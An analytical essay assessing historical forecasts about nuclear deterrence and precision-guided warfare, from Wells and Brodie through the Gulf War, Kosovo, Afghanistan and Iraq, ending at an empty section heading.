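Wells (1914), in *The World Set Free*, imagined airmen dropping "atomic bombs" on cities. He took much of the science from a book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy. OneTubeRadio's *Atomic Bombs in 1914* (2014) notes that he set the war in 1956 and got some details wrong, such as having the bombs explode for weeks. In a later preface, Wells called himself "rather a slow prophet" and admitted that he may have chosen late dates partly to hedge. His date was only eleven years too late, though nobody in 1914 knew how to make such a weapon. He was wrong about the politics, because in the novel, according to the University of Illinois Library's *H. G. Wells. The World Set Free*, nations disband in favour of a world government rather than risk using the bombs again.

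In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association that experiments had shown that hopes of releasing the atom's energy were "moonshine", according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933). He was right about the method he knew, which used far more energy to fire particles at atoms than it released. In *England 1933*, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard recalled thinking about this remark as he walked through London, and realising that a chain reaction might be possible. If an atom hit by one neutron released two, and each of those hit another atom, the reaction would double at every step. Szilard had already read Wells's novel. According to the nuclear history blog Restricted Data, he had this idea more than five years before anyone discovered fission, the splitting of heavy atoms that makes it work. He patented the idea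 in secret, but other people did not take him seriously.

In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, told the British government that about a kilogram of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would be enough for a bomb. The true figure for a bare sphere is about fifty kilograms, but their error helped persuade officials that a bomb was practical. They also wrote that no shelter would effectively protect large numbers of people, and that the best reply to a German bomb would be to threaten Germany with a similar one. They had described the central idea of nuclear deterrence five years before the first nuclear test.

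Some senior Americans still doubted the new weapons in 1945. President Truman recalled that his chief of staff, Admiral William Leahy, told him, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the bomb would never go off. But Leahy's expertise was in chemical explosives. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had organised American wartime research, was right about the bomb but too sceptical about missiles. In December 1945 he told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket carrying an atomic bomb would be impossible for many years, and that Americans could leave it out of their thinking. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile less than twelve years later. Bush's forecast wasn't clearly false, since "many years" could mean twelve, but his advice was bad because governments often need that long to prepare.

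### Brodie's argument

*The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), drafted within about six months of Hiroshima, was one of the first serious studies of what the bomb meant for strategy. Brodie, then best known as a historian of naval technology, wrote the two military chapters.

He began by arguing that one to ten bombs could destroy any city in the world, and that ten of the type dropped on Nagasaki would be enough to remove New York from the national economy. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer expected the price to fall to about a million dollars a bomb, less than the cost of two B-17 bombers. A country with 5,000 bombs that needed 500 hits could therefore lose nine out of ten and still succeed.

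Brodie then argued that there was no adequate defence and very little prospect of one. On their best day, 28 August 1944, Britain's defences shot down 97 of the 101 flying bombs that approached England. If the other four had been atomic bombs, he wrote, the survivors in London would not have considered the record good. Defences that wore down a bomber force over many missions would be too slow, because an atomic attack might need only one mission.

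For the same reason, having more bombs than the enemy would not give a country much security. If 2,000 bombs were enough for either side to destroy the other's economy, it would make little difference that one side had 6,000.

The bomb seemed to favour whoever struck first, and Oppenheimer had called it a weapon for aggressors. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that this was true only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation. A state that destroyed its enemy's cities and then lost its own would suffer more than any defeated country in history. Retaliation did not have to be certain to deter an attack, so long as the attacker believed there was a good chance of it.

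Brodie therefore argued that a country's first task was to make sure it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, an ability strategists now call second-strike capability. He wanted bombs and their delivery vehicles spread over many sites, underground where possible, with their own communications and a commander authorized to act if the government had been destroyed. The American military had existed mainly to win wars, but Brodie wrote that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

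Like Bloch, he thought that modern war was already irrational before the bomb, but he concluded that horror alone would not prevent it. He expected the bomb to encourage aggression if one side could use it without fear of retaliation.

| Brodie's forecast in 1946 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries will be able to make bombs in quantity within five to ten years | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and had a growing stockpile by the early 1950s | Right |
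| No adequate defence is likely | Defences can stop some missiles, but not a large nuclear attack | Right so far |
| Rockets will probably have a shorter range than aircraft | The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957 | Wrong |
| An enormous increase in the bomb's power is unlikely | In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen device about 500 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb | Wrong |
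| Forces for retaliation will be at dispersed, protected sites on land | Missiles went into underground silos, but also into submarines, which are harder to find | Partly right |
| If retaliation is nearly certain, the bomb will strongly inhibit aggression | No great power has started a major war against another that could retaliate in kind | Right so far, though people dispute the cause |

Arms Control Wonk (2014), a blog on nuclear policy, says that Brodie made some mistakes but that nobody was more prescient about the nuclear future. Comparison with other forecasts of 1945 supports this. Admiral Chester Nimitz reassured Americans that people had been able to devise a defence against every weapon so far. Brodie answered that past defences had only reduced the damage, and that this would not be enough against atomic bombs. The British thought they had an answer to the submarine after 1918,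 but submarines then sank over 23 million tons of shipping. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, said other countries would take so long to make a bomb that it was a problem for Americans' grandchildren. Brodie thought that a country would make one much faster if it knew the bomb was possible and could read the official American report on how it was made.

Brodie took the physicists' description of the weapon seriously and asked how an opponent would respond to it. Nimitz asked the same question but considered only defences, although the response that mattered was retaliation.

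Brodie (1957), in *Implications of Nuclear Weapons in Total War*, reviewed the first decade of opinions about the bomb and found that almost none had been too extravagant and that only the conservative guesses had been hopelessly wrong. People had expected bombs to stay scarce, expensive, bulky and no more powerful than the one used at Nagasaki. Brodie had made a version of the last mistake himself, though he didn't mention it. His verdict is fair for forecasts of the weapons' capabilities, but forecasts of how people would use them were often far too extravagant.

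### World government, Snow's ten years and Kennedy's twenty powers

In the late 1940s, many scientists and writers said that the world had to choose between a world government and destruction. In *Unpopular Essays* (1950), Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred, one of three things would happen by the end of the century: human life would end, civilisation would collapse into barbarism, or a single government would control all the major weapons. None of the three happened. Instead, rival states deterred each other, an outcome Brodie had described four years earlier, so Russell's exception for the unforeseeable doesn't apply.

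In his introduction to the book by Brodie and colleagues, Frederick Dunn explained why even international control of the bomb would be hard to achieve. A country that secretly kept a few bombs after all the others gave theirs up could dominate them, so the reward for cheating would grow as disarmament progressed. The United States proposed international control in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

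C.P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist, gave a shorter deadline. He told American scientists in December 1960 that some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years at most if the arms race continued without an agreement on tests and other countries joined in. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests above ground, but they kept testing underground and building weapons. Snow's forecast could generously be called untested, because his condition only half held. The closest events to what he feared were the crashes of American bombers in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. The conventional explosive in some of their bombs detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

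If by "a certainty" Snow meant a 95% chance over ten years, he was estimating a risk of about 26% a year. At that rate, the chance of no such explosion between 1960 and 2026 would be about three in a billion, so the risk can't have stayed close to his estimate.

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that, "unless we are successful", there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were six by 1970, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having nuclear weapons. India tested a device in 1974. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

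Kennedy's condition matters because governments did act on the fear. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and the United States pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons programmes. These efforts made the forecast partly self-defeating. The forecast was also too high because people tended to count the countries that could build a bomb, many of which never wanted one badly enough. Some had an American promise of protection, and others, such as Sweden, studied the option closely and decided a bomb would make them less safe.

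The US Army expected that atomic weapons would be used on the battlefield, and it reorganised to prepare for this. From 1956 it rebuilt its infantry divisions around five self-contained "battle groups", which would spread out so that a single atomic bomb could not kill too many men. It gave its troops nuclear rockets and later a nuclear launcher small enough to carry on a jeep. Andrew Bacevich's history *The Pentomic Era* (1986) argues that the army was also trying to stay relevant while most of the money was going to the air force. Officers found the new divisions hard to command and too weak for ordinary fighting, and the army began to abandon the design in 1961. The army had nuclear weapons available in its next large war, in Vietnam, but did not use them.

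### What was the bomb supposed to change?

In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the period after 1945 the "Long Peace." He meant peace between the United States and the Soviet Union, and knew that many wars had been fought elsewhere. Political scientists have offered several explanations for this peace.

Robert Jervis, in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), argued that once both sides have a second-strike capability, neither can win a war in any useful sense, however many weapons it has. He expected this to prevent war between the superpowers, make serious crises rare and help preserve the existing division of territory. Kenneth Waltz went further in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He thought even a small nuclear force would deter an attack, because leaders do not gamble when they might lose whole cities. So the slow spread of nuclear weapons, he argued, might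 make the world safer.

John Mueller thought the bomb was largely irrelevant to the absence of war between great powers. In *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989), he compared war to duelling and slavery, which people once considered normal and later found repulsive. He argued that the First World War had turned most of the developed world against war, and that the Second would not have happened without Hitler. After 1945, the victors were fairly content with what they had and remembered what a conventional world war was like. He compared nuclear war to a jump from a fiftieth-floor window, which is more frightening than a jump from the fifth floor, though people who are reasonably happy with life will not do either.

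Brodie had anticipated the main objection to Mueller's argument. In 1946 he wrote that revulsion against war had probably been deeper and more widespread in the 1930s than ever before. It did not prevent war, because a few irresponsible rulers and their generals thought they could attack other countries at little loss to themselves. The fear of conventional war, which Mueller considers a sufficient deterrent, did not stop Hitler. Brodie hoped that the certainty of retaliation would at least persuade such a ruler's military supporters that aggression would bring heavy losses. Mueller can reply that rulers like Hitler are very rare, which is true, but then we can't say that his explanation has been tested against one since 1945.

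Other critics agree that nuclear weapons deter attacks but argue that they changed international politics less than Jervis and Waltz said. If a country is safe once it can retaliate, it has little reason to build more weapons or look for ways to destroy the enemy's. By Brodie's count in 1957, no more than 200 cities accounted for the economic war potential of either the United States or the Soviet Union. Yet the American stockpile passed 31,000 warheads in 1967, and the Soviet one reached about 40,000 in the 1980s. Both countries aimed weapons at the other's missiles, and the United States spent heavily on tracking Soviet submarines.

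Brendan Rittenhouse Green argues in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) that American leaders in the 1970s kept competing because they doubted the balance was stable, and even used arms control to steer the competition towards areas where the United States was ahead. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), argue that such competition is rational, because a country that can retaliate today may not be able to in twenty years. More accurate missiles, better sensors and perhaps AI could help an attacker find and destroy weapons that are now hidden.

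Lieber, Press and Green explain the arms race better than Jervis, who blamed it largely on leaders who had not understood their situation. Some of them surely hadn't, but his theory predicts that leaders will be cautious because the danger is obvious, so it is awkward for him to say that they missed its implications for forty years. Lieber, Press and Green's argument does not show that great-power war is likely, however, since no leader in all that time trusted an advantage enough to use it.

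### How long must the peace last to prove anything?

Great powers also went long periods without fighting each other before nuclear weapons existed. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, discusses the work of Azar Gat, who points out that the nineteenth century had two such periods, both shorter than the current one. The European great powers did not fight each other between 1815 and 1854, or between 1871 and 1914. Someone writing in 1913 could have pointed to 42 years of peace as evidence that industrial weapons had made war obsolete.

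Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, calculated how unusual the period since 1945 is. He used a database of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and a simple model proposed by the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson in the 1940s. In this model, wars start at random at a constant average rate, about one every two years. Their sizes follow a power law, which means that most are fairly small but a few are enormously larger than the rest. Under these assumptions, a long period without a very large war can occur by chance, even if the underlying risk has not changed.

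Clauset counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 soldiers in battle, as a quarter of the wars in the database did. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He dated wars by when they began, so the Second World War belongs to the earlier period. He then simulated many histories in which the risk never changed, and 62% of them contained a 64-year stretch at least as quiet as 1940 to 2003. He found that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about a hundred years after 2003 before chance became an unlikely explanation for it by the usual statistical standard. The University of Colorado Boulder (2018) gives a range of 100 to 140 years. Even with no large wars, it would take most of that time.

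The 62% is the probability of a quiet stretch appearing anywhere in the 181 years. That is the right number for judging an explanation that someone came up with after noticing the peace. Brodie gave his reason in 1946, so a fairer test of it looks only at the later period. If 24 large wars started at random times over 181 years, the chance that five or fewer would start in the last 64 is about 10%, which is more suggestive but still well short of proof.

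Clauset says that there may have been a change, but not a dramatic one, and that any test is weak because there have been so few large wars. He told Nautilus that a richer model, with information about who fought and why, might need fewer years to detect a change.

Other researchers have found a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, estimated the most likely date of a break in the series and found that battle deaths probably shifted downwards around 1950. The University of York's *Study settles the score on whether the modern world is less violent* (2020) describes a similar analysis, which suggests that the world became more peaceful in the previous 30 years. The headline overstates how settled the question is, given how much the studies disagree.

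A more basic objection, from Spagat and colleagues, is that Clauset's database leaves out too many wars. For the nineteenth century it includes only states that Britain or France recognised, so it contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and it omits the American Civil War. This makes the past look more peaceful than it was. When Spagat and colleagues used a newer list of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, they found strong evidence that such wars became less frequent after 1950. This is a good reason to think that conventional war declined and to give Clauset's result less weight.

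However, a decline in 1950 doesn't prove that the bomb caused it. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb the year before, which fits the deterrence explanation well. But Spagat and colleagues emphasise the Korean War, in which each side tried to conquer the other's half of the country and failed. They argue that the superpowers learned from this to accept the existing borders and manage their rivalry. Large numbers of American troops also stayed in Europe from then on. The statistics cover all kinds of wars, most of them between countries without nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence of why the United States and the Soviet Union did not fight.

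### Fighting between nuclear-armed states

Nuclear weapons have not stopped all fighting between countries that have them. Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea after both countries had tested the bomb. Soviet and Chinese troops killed each other on their border in 1969. In 1946 Brodie, who was thinking of a major war, found it hard to see how fear could stop two countries from using the bomb but not from going to war. Jervis later noted that American planners had hardly considered limited war, in which both sides deliberately hold back, until they had to fight one in Korea.

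India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Early in 1999, Pakistani soldiers dressed as militants occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India took most of them back in about two months of fighting that killed roughly a thousand soldiers. That many deaths passes the usual threshold for a war, so the claim that nuclear states never fight wars with each other is false. But India kept its troops and aircraft on its own side of the line, although crossing it would have made the fighting easier.

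Pessimists argue that the bomb caused the Kargil war, because Pakistan's generals thought it would protect them from a large Indian response. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox. If both sides are confident that a full-scale war won't happen, each may feel freer to start a small one. Optimists stress that the war was much smaller than the ones India and Pakistan fought in 1965 and 1971, before either had nuclear weapons.

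India has become less cautious since. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May struck targets in Pakistan itself, including in Punjab, its most populous province. Over the next three days the two countries attacked each other's air bases with missiles and drones before agreeing to a ceasefire on 10 May. Waltz would have expected the fighting to stop quickly, as it did, but he would have found it harder to explain why two nuclear powers attacked each other's air bases at all. Each round of fighting that ends without nuclear war may encourage both governments to go further next time.

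The war in Ukraine gives similarly mixed evidence. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, having returned the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in the 1990s. The United States and its allies sent weapons but no armies, and President Biden said that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would mean a third world war. Russia did not bomb the depots in Poland through which many of the weapons passed. Both sides behaved much as Jervis would have predicted. The invasion is harder to reconcile with Mueller's argument, since a large European state chose a war of conquest 77 years after the last one on that scale.

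Russia's nuclear weapons did not scare Ukraine into surrendering or stop it from attacking Russian territory. Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed bombers from Russia's nuclear forces. Russia had repeatedly hinted that it might use nuclear weapons, but the threats were not very credible, because a nuclear strike on a non-nuclear neighbour would have seriously harmed Russia's own interests for an uncertain gain. Argentina seems to have reasoned the same way when it seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Nuclear weapons seem to deter attacks on a country's survival much better than attacks on its border regions, overseas territories or forces in the field.

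### Deterrence or luck?

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small practice charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain, who was out of contact with Moscow and thought war might have started, wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and a senior officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed that a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight on clouds.

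Such incidents support an old objection to theories of deterrence. Watts (1984), in *The Foundations of US Air Doctrine*, argues that these theories are little more than the American bombing doctrine of the 1930s, updated for nuclear weapons. He says both leave out "friction", the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's word for the danger, fatigue, chance and bad information that make real war different from war on paper. Brodie's theory assumes an aggressor who compares the gains from an attack with the losses from retaliation, and the captain of B-59 was poorly placed to do that because he was hot, exhausted and badly informed.

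This is a serious problem for the view that deterrence is automatic, but friction can also strengthen deterrence. A leader planning a surprise attack to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons has to assume that some bombs will miss, some orders will arrive late and some submarines will be in unexpected places. Brodie's argument requires only a good chance of retaliation, which friction makes very hard to rule out.

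People also disagree about whether a near-miss is evidence of luck or of effective safeguards. If Petrov was the last thing preventing a war, the world was extremely lucky. But his superiors may well have waited for confirmation from radar, in which case the system had other safeguards and the danger was smaller. The records don't show what would have happened if he had reported an attack.

The absence of nuclear war is itself weak evidence, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that the risk of nuclear war has been the same every year since August 1945, and will stay the same:

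| Yearly risk | Chance of no nuclear war in the 81 years to 2026 | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 makes a constant risk of 5% a year very unlikely. But such a record is only about twice as likely with a yearly risk of 0.1% as with 1%, so somebody who couldn't decide between those two figures in 1945 should still be fairly uncertain now. The difference matters a great deal because at 1% a year, a nuclear war within the next century is more likely than not. The real risk must also have varied, and was surely higher in October 1962 than in most other months.

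Even if the risk of war between great powers is now very low, we can't tell how much of that is due to nuclear weapons. Jervis and Mueller both correctly expected that the United States and the Soviet Union would not fight. They disagreed about what would have happened without nuclear weapons, which nobody can observe. India and Pakistan offer a rough comparison, since they were already rivals before they got the bomb and have fought smaller wars since. But the war of 1971 had also split Pakistan in two, which removed one cause of conflict and left Pakistan much weaker than India.

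## Did precision weapons make wars short and decisive?

By the late 1970s Soviet leaders had accepted that nobody could win a nuclear war. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the Soviet General Staff in 1977, later wrote that only the suicidal could gamble on a nuclear first strike. But he thought conventional weapons might soon take over many of the tasks of nuclear ones. The United States was developing precision-guided munitions (bombs, shells and missiles that steer themselves to their targets) and radars that could pick out moving tanks far behind the front. Soviet officers wrote more than American officers about how these technologies would change war.

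### From the Soviet General Staff to the Pentagon

In 1984 Ogarkov predicted that new technology would increase the destructive potential of conventional weapons "by at least an order of magnitude" (a factor of ten) and bring them closer to weapons of mass destruction. *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, a study by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute, quotes this prediction. FitzGerald (1987), in *Marshal Ogarkov and the New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs*, found the same idea in many Soviet articles of the 1980s. Soviet writers argued in these articles that accurate conventional missiles could do jobs once reserved for nuclear weapons, without contaminating ground that their own troops had to cross. It is not always clear whether they were forecasting or proposing because, as FitzGerald notes, Soviet writers often described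 American plans as a way of discussing their own.

The Soviets called the new combination of technologies a reconnaissance-strike complex. Sensors on aircraft or satellites find a target, a computer network passes its position to a launcher, and a guided weapon hits it, ideally within minutes. If most weapons hit something important, an army needs far fewer of them, and fewer aircraft, guns and supply trucks to deliver them. Mass therefore matters less, and an enemy who gathers his forces for an attack makes them easier to find. An army with a good enough system could also hit headquarters, bridges and power stations across a whole country at once, without first defeating the enemy army at the border.

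The Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that compared American and Soviet strength, noticed these writings. Its director, Andrew Marshall, later recalled that because the Soviets seemed very concerned, his office thought it would be useful to invest more in such weapons and worry them further. Around the start of 1991, he asked Andrew Krepinevich, an army officer on his staff, to judge whether the Soviets were right. Krepinevich concluded that they were in *The Military-Technical Revolution*, written in 1992 (Krepinevich 2002). This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Soviets had been writing about American projects and the Pentagon was now reading those Soviet writings.

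Krepinevich thought armed forces might become ten or more times as capable as those of the previous 10 to 20 years. He thought they might strike an enemy's "jugular" at the start of a war, without first defeating most of its army, and get strategic results fairly quickly. But he compared the situation with the early 1920s, when tanks and aircraft existed but few people knew how to use them, and expected the change to take another decade or two. He warned that opponents would respond with decoys, tunnels, jamming, mobility and nuclear weapons.

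### The Gulf War of 1991

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition attacked Iraqi forces from the air for 43 days from 17 January 1991, and its ground troops drove them out in the last 100 hours. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, counts 240 deaths among 795,000 coalition troops, or fewer than one in 3,000. Israel lost soldiers at more than ten times that rate when it won the 1967 war in six days.

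Almost nobody had expected such low losses. The best published forecast of coalition casualties was three times too high, the next best six times, and most more than ten times. Some official projections were reportedly more than 200 times too high. The surprise did much to persuade people that war had changed. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Less than Splendid Little War*, American military leaders presented the victory as a model of future war.

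Yet most of the bombs were unguided. In *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Krepinevich puts the guided share at 7%. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited government programmes for Congress, counted 19 unguided munitions for every guided one, a guided share of 5%.

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) also checked claims by the Pentagon and manufacturers about the guided weapons. They had reported that 80% of the bombs dropped by the F-117 stealth aircraft hit their targets; the auditors put the figure between 41% and 60%. Manufacturers had promised one bomb per target, but the coalition dropped an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones on each target it destroyed. Sensors advertised as working in all weather had trouble with cloud, smoke, dust and humidity. The auditors warned against drawing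 broad lessons, because the coalition had had nearly six months to prepare and the Iraqis had used few, if any, electronic countermeasures.

The Air Force's supporters were furious. *GAO Launches a Dud*, an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, attacked an earlier summary of the audit, saying it was difficult to imagine worse military advice. The tonnage figures are a poor measure of accuracy. Reports of damage came in slowly, so crews may well have bombed targets already destroyed, and GAO admitted that it often could not link particular weapons to particular results. The lower hit rate for the F-117 is harder to dismiss.

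But even the lower hit rate was a huge improvement on earlier wars. The Project on Defense Alternatives compares what it took to hit a 6,000-square-foot target with a 2,000-pound bomb. In the Second World War it took 9,000 bombs and 1,500 flights by B-17s, in Vietnam 176 bombs and 44 flights, and in 1991 a single laser-guided bomb. If only 41% of bombs hit, the figure of one bomb is too optimistic, but four would have an 88% chance of at least one hit, assuming the bombs hit or miss independently.

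Accurate weapons did not help against targets that nobody had found. The coalition judged that it had destroyed 16 of the 21 nuclear, biological and chemical sites on its list. United Nations inspectors later visited more than 60 places in connection with Iraq's chemical weapons alone.

### Biddle's explanation

Biddle argued that technology did not explain the low losses by itself. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, had lost less than a quarter of theirs. Many of these units fought back. American marines used 1960s tanks that lacked the modern sights, guns and armour of the army's M1A1, but they lost fewer tanks than the army did. In exercises in the Californian desert, American units with M1A1s almost always lost to a skilled opposing force that simulated Soviet T-72s.

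Iraqi incompetence doesn't explain the result by itself either. The British fought badly led Italians in 1941, and Israel fought badly led Arab armies in 1967, but both lost soldiers at at least ten times the coalition's rate. Biddle concluded that the two causes magnified each other's effects, because modern weapons made mistakes far more damaging and the Iraqis made a lot of them.

His best evidence is the Battle of 73 Easting, named after a line on the map. On 26 February 1991, in a sandstorm, three American cavalry troops ran into a Republican Guard brigade. One troop, with 9 tanks and 12 lighter vehicles, destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. In all, the Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles gave away the tanks' positions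 and could not stop a shell. The Iraqis' forward posts also failed to warn them. Many crews had left their tanks to shelter from air attacks, and some probably took the first explosions for another raid.

Researchers had reconstructed the battle in detail, so they could run it again on a computer with some of the conditions changed:

| Conditions in the simulation | American vehicles lost, out of 68 |
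|---|---|
| As in the real battle, with both Iraqi mistakes | 2 |
| Iraqis have warning but are not dug in | About 2 |
| Iraqis are dug in but have no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis are dug in and have warning | Almost 50 |
| Both mistakes, Americans have no thermal sights | 16 |
| Iraqis have warning but are not dug in, Americans have no thermal sights | 39 |
| Both mistakes, Americans have neither thermal sights nor control of the air | 40 |
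| Both mistakes, Americans arrive strung out | More than 25 |

Thermal sights detect heat, so they work at night and through blowing sand. But they were useless against tanks that stayed below ground until the Americans came close, so digging in mattered a great deal once the crews were ready to fight.

Biddle used these results to argue against a revolution in military affairs. He thought that new weapons were widening the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but would change little between armies of similar skill, and he later developed this into a general theory of battle. However, the table also contains good evidence for the enthusiasts. When the Iraqis made the same two mistakes, American technology cut losses from 40 vehicles to 2. An Iraqi brigade that corrected only one mistake still faced annihilation, and few armies are good enough to avoid both. The simulation also covers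 only one battle in a flat desert, and Biddle says that it can't replace evidence from real fighting.

Other scholars disagreed with Biddle for different reasons, and *Reflecting on the Revolution in Military Affairs* (Collins and Futter, 2016) summarises two of their replies. The political scientist Daryl Press gave skill even more credit than Biddle had. At Burqan in Kuwait, two Iraqi brigades attacked lightly armed marines under cover of fog and smoke from burning oil wells. The marines destroyed at least 100 armoured vehicles without losing a man, before the smoke cleared enough for aircraft and artillery to help. This is good evidence that soldiers could win easily without the most advanced weapons, but it does not answer Biddle's question about 1941 and 1967. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts argued that the Iraqis had in effect fought on the coalition's terms by sitting still under air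 attack. They did not think the war had been a revolution, because a revolution would also require new doctrine and organisation.

### Lifting the fog of war

The claims became bolder during the 1990s. Admiral William Owens, the second most senior American officer from 1994 to 1996, wanted to connect sensors, communications and weapons into a "system of systems". In *Lifting the Fog of War* (2000), he argued that technology could let commanders see a battlefield 200 miles on each side, day or night, in any weather. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka introduced the idea of network-centric warfare in a 1998 article, partly by analogy with companies such as Walmart. They argued that well-connected forces would share information and act so fast that the enemy would run out of options.

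Official documents made similar promises. *Joint Vision 2010*, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff published in 1996, said that by 2010 American forces should be able to stop relying on massed forces even in the most intense operations. In 1997 the Air Force claimed that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to find and target anything of consequence on Earth almost in real time. *Joint Vision 2020*, from 2000, promised "full spectrum dominance", meaning victory in every kind of operation from peacekeeping to major war. But it was more careful about information than Owens, and warned that the fog of war would remain and that future wars would be neither easy nor bloodless.

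Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst who later scored his own forecasts, disputed the enthusiasts' claims in *Beware the "RMA'nia!"*, published by Brookings. He thought computers were improving much faster than sensors, engines or armour, and that a fast network is of little use if the information in it is poor. He quotes Paul Van Riper, a retired marine general, as saying, "We had information dominance in Somalia." But when American troops were in Mogadishu, the capital, between 1992 and 1994, their opponents fired about 60 mortars, and the Americans found and destroyed about two of them.

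In 2002 Van Riper commanded the imaginary enemy in a very large American military exercise. He sent orders by motorcycle so that nobody could intercept them, then attacked the fleet with missiles and small boats. Krepinevich reports that his side damaged or sank more than a dozen ships. The organisers then refloated the ships and continued the exercise.

### Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its attacks on Albanians in Kosovo, a province of Serbia. Several allied leaders expected President Slobodan Milošević to give in within days, but he held out for 78. About 30% of the weapons were guided. NATO got its way without any combat deaths, so the campaign is good evidence that precision made bombing safer for the attacker. It is weaker evidence that bombing alone could win quickly. NATO was also openly discussing an invasion, and Russia had stopped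 supporting Milošević's position. Malkasian, in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*, points out that substantial Kosovar forces were fighting on the ground, but that this did not change the verdict that air power could largely achieve American goals.

The Serbian army hid its vehicles and built decoys. NATO claimed during the war to have destroyed about 120 tanks, and its investigators later found 26 wrecks, though the Serbs may have taken others away. On 7 May, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The bombs struck the building the planners had chosen, but the planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency.

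In Afghanistan, where roughly 60% of the weapons were guided, small teams of American special forces directed air strikes for local allies. The campaign began on 7 October 2001, and the Taliban lost Kabul on 13 November. The following March, in Operation Anaconda, American forces used sensors to search a fairly small area of mountains before an attack, but missed half of al-Qaeda's positions and at least 350 fighters, according to Collins and Futter. The war lasted almost twenty years, and the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021.

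The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 came closest to what the enthusiasts had promised. Guided weapons made up 70% of the total. In 1991 a list of targets had taken several days to produce, and the Navy had to fly it out to its aircraft carriers. In 2003 aircraft could attack within hours, and sometimes minutes, of a report. American troops took Baghdad in three weeks with a much smaller army than in 1991. But the network failed to detect an Iraqi armoured counterattack on one of the leading American divisions, and it could not find the irregular fighters who attacked supply convoys in the south. Twice, aircraft bombed places where intelligence had put Saddam Hussein. He was at neither, or had already left, and soldiers found him hiding underground that December.

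By then an insurgency had started. About 140 American troops died before President Bush announced the end of major combat on 1 May 2003, and more than 4,300 died between then and the withdrawal in 2011. The insurgents looked like everyone else until they fired or set off a bomb, so sensors often had nothing to detect. Collins and Futter add that heavy use of air strikes, artillery and tanks in Fallujah in 2004 turned civilians against the occupation and brought the insurgents recruits. In 2007 the United States decided to add 92,000 people to its army and marines, although *Joint Vision 2010* had predicted that massed forces would become unnecessary by 2010.

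Some of Krepinevich's claims can be defended on the grounds that they were about wars between armies, not occupations like the one in Iraq. *Joint Vision 2020* cannot be defended this way because it explicitly covered every kind of operation. The distinction is also of little help to a government that went to war partly because it expected a quick, cheap victory.

### Future Combat Systems

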